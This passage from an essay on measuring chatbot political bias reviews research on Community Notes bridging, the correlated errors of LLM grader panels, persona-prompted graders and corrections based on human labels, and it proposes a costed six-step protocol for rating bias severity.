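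Evidence from the platform itself is weaker. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch to bridging in early 2022. Contributors split less cleanly into two camps after the switch, but the new method gave fewer notes a verdict than the old one. Independent evaluators rated 80 notes from each period. The later notes had a higher average rating, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155).

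Less partisan ratings aren't necessarily more honest. In September 2022, Community Notes began basing people's eligibility to write notes on how often their ratings matched the final verdict. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the smaller political camp then shrank from 41.6% to 36.2% of raters, and that the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They interpret this as conformity. Bertani and colleagues saw a similar decline after the earlier change and suggest that people had started to look beyond their own side. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, so it seems wise not to reward raters for agreeing with the rest of a panel.

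Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose scores are predictable once the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint. This avoids penalizing raters just for disagreeing with the others, but it can also favor raters with a consistent political bias, since their scores are predictable too.

### When one side is right

Bridging keeps an accurate note hidden if one side rejects it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to be published.

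Some good notes fail for lack of ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 notes that met every other main requirement but fell short on general helpfulness. About a third would have passed with more ratings of the same quality. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the method suppressed about 1% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% in larger and apparently sparser datasets. A severity panel can avoid this problem by having everyone rate every text, but doing so won't help with a true statement that one party refuses to accept.

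Bridging doesn't force equal results for both parties, however. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found that it flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025). Raters accepted 10% of the notes proposed on Republican posts and 7% of those on Democratic posts, Wolfson College, Oxford reports. That difference in acceptance rates explains a ratio of only about 1.4. Most of the rest must come from people proposing more notes on Republican posts, since bridging doesn't control which posts people annotate.

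Balancing a panel by party may also miss other divisions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most, though some of these may have been worse notes. Two Republicans who trust official statistics to different degrees could likewise disagree about whether an answer that relies on them is biased.

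*Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) reports that X developed and tested its single-line system in the United States, where one dimension describes political disagreement well. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries in which X's line matched the left-right divide, but the system left too much polarising content around elections without notes.

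An evaluator could use the same equation to rate bias severity, with i_u as a rater's strictness, i_n as the severity that both sides recognise, and the product of the viewpoints as political tilt. But the evaluator would still have to choose a default for answers on which the two sides disagree. An answer that only Republicans object to will pass if answers count as biased only when both sides see bias, but fail if they count as neutral only when both sides accept them.

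### How many votes an LLM panel is worth

Averaging several LLM graders reduces error only to the extent that they make different errors. If n graders' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth this many independent graders:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three graders with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders (3 / 2.2). Ten are equivalent to about 1.6, and adding more could never raise the total above about 1.7 (1 / 0.6).

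Hossain and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on two sets of general comparisons. Using models from different companies made little difference. On the first set, the average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But this didn't always make the panel more accurate. On the first set, a majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On the second set, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

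*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine somewhat older models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were worth only 2.2 independent graders. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on two others.

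AI raters may share more of their errors as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

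None of these studies used political ratings, and the formula can't detect every shared error. If all three graders add half a point to every right-leaning answer, the correlation of their errors on those answers doesn't change. Choosing graders with different politics doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors either, as the closely agreeing graders in *PoliticsBench* showed.

### Graders in partisan roles

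Telling one grader to score as a Democrat and another as a Republican is an easy way to imitate a balanced panel, but the existing evidence gives little reason to trust it. When Giorgi and colleagues gave small models the traits of real annotators, the models' biases had almost no relation to the annotators'.

The experiments by Gordon and colleagues suggest why. A classifier with no information about the annotator had an average error of 0.90. Their model reduced this to 0.81 when given only the annotator's groups, such as race, gender and politics, and to 0.61 when also given information about the individual. Most of the improvement came from the information about the individual, but a partisan role supplies only a group. A model playing that role also lacks the training on real ratings that even the group-only version had.

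Assigning a grader a political role also fails to reproduce the disagreement within a political group. Shen and Rosé's right-leaning annotators often disagreed about which side a post came from, while ten copies of a grader in the same role would probably make nearly the same errors.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how current models in partisan roles and real partisans rate the severity of political bias. It would be easy to run. Suppose Republicans score a set of left-leaning answers 0.5 points higher than Democrats do, but a model grader scores them 1.5 points higher in the Republican role than in the Democratic one. The roles would then be exaggerating the real difference. Matching the partisans' average scores wouldn't be enough to validate the roles, because they might still disagree with the partisans about which answers are most biased.

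### Correcting graders with human labels

Researchers can use human scores for a sample of the texts to correct a grader's other scores. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a test of this at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen LLMs judged feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. The graders accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

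| Method | Largest error in a model's estimated quality |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 graders | 14.8% |
| Reject feedback if at least four graders object | 2.8% |
| Regression using five human-labelled datasets | 1.2% |

The regression estimates how often each grader accepts correct feedback and how often it catches errors. The regression beat every ensemble the researchers tried, but the labels took about 200 person-hours to produce.

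The simplest version of the idea needs one line of algebra. Suppose a grader of political bias catches 25% of biased answers and wrongly flags 4% of unbiased ones. If it flags 8.2% of a chatbot's answers, the true share of biased answers is

(0.082 − 0.04) / (0.25 − 0.04) = 0.20

The chatbot is biased in 20% of its answers, although the grader flags only 8.2%. This estimate is sensitive to the grader's false-alarm rate, and would fall to 16% if that rate were 5% instead of 4%. As with other anchors, each political side needs its own correction. Suppose the chatbot is biased in 20% of its answers on each side, and the grader catches 50% of bias towards the left but 25% of bias towards the right. The grader will then flag 13.2% of the left-leaning answers and 8.2% of the right-leaning ones.

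Better prompting is cheaper than human labels. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways to reduce bias in five graders, all now fairly old. The most successful method had the grader reason step by step and fill in a rubric, then repeat this with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each comparison cost about $0.015 with Claude and $0.001 with Gemini.

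The largest bias Soumik found was toward formatting. Four of the five graders strongly preferred formatted answers to plain prose with the same content, while two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. If a chatbot used bullet points for one party's policies and paragraphs for the other's, a grader with this preference could seem politically biased. Soumik did not test political bias, and a better prompt may not change what a grader rates as neutral.

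Human labels will remain a large part of the cost. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can more than halve the number of human labels needed.

The correction also passes the human sample's political tilt on to the grader. Suppose Democrats give left-leaning answers 1.0 and right-leaning ones 2.0, and Republicans do the reverse. A sample that is 70% Democratic will average 1.3 for left-leaning answers and 1.7 for right-leaning ones. A grader that gave both sides 1.5 would appear to be off by 0.2 points on each, and correcting it to match the sample would create a 0.4-point gap between the two sides. A balanced sample would leave the grader unchanged, but only because the two parties' tilts in this example are equal and opposite.

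### A protocol for rating bias severity

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot's answers are more severely biased towards one side than the other. The chatbot answers 200 pairs of opposing requests, and raters score each of the 400 answers from 0 to 3. The costs below are rough estimates that assume $20 an hour for people's time.

1. Mask the answers. Remove the names of the chatbot, its maker and the user, remove party names where the meaning survives, and convert everything to plain text. This keeps labels and formatting from affecting the scores. A script can do most of it, and checking the results might take five hours ($100). Fact-checkers work separately from unmasked copies.

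2. Add 40 mirrored pairs of short texts, since they can reveal a tilt that all the raters share. Two Democrats and two Republicans first have to agree that the texts in each pair are equally severe. At an hour of work per pair, this costs about $800. Some topics will drop out because the parties can't agree on a fair mirror image, so the test will say less about those topics.

3. Have four LLMs score all 480 texts three times each. Three should be leading models from different companies and one a small open-weight model, whose errors are more likely to differ. Repeating the runs reduces random error, and comparing the models shows how far the result depends on the grader. At the price Soumik reports for Claude Sonnet 4, the 5,760 scores would cost about $90. The evaluator shouldn't treat agreement among the four as four independent votes.

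4. Have people score 50 left-leaning answers, 50 right-leaning answers and all 80 mirrored texts. Five Democrats, five Republicans and five independents rate each text, without seeing anyone else's scores, and their pay doesn't depend on agreement. This sample provides the standard for correcting the graders. At two minutes per rating, the 2,700 ratings take 90 hours and cost $1,800, far more than the LLMs.

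5. Correct each grader separately for left-leaning and right-leaning answers, once using the Democrats' scores as the standard and once using the Republicans'. Publish both results, with the independents' scores beside them. If the chatbot's left-leaning answers come out as more biased by both parties' standards, the finding doesn't depend on which party is right. If the two standards point in opposite directions, the evaluator should say that the direction is unresolved. This takes perhaps a day of analysis ($160), and the evaluator may have to give up a single headline number.

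6. Treat an answer as disputed if the Democrats' and Republicans' averages differ by at least one point. With only five raters from each party, this would happen by chance about 11% of the time even if the parties agreed, assuming that individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. Ten new raters from each party should therefore score every disputed answer, which lowers the chance of a false alarm in the new ratings to about 2.5%. For 20 disputed answers, this costs about $270. If the dispute turns on a factual claim, the evidence decides it, even against a majority of both parties. If it turns on wording or values, the evaluator publishes both parties' scores for that answer. Disputed answers stay in each party's totals, because leaving them out could make a chatbot look neutral just by removing the answers that one side objects to most.
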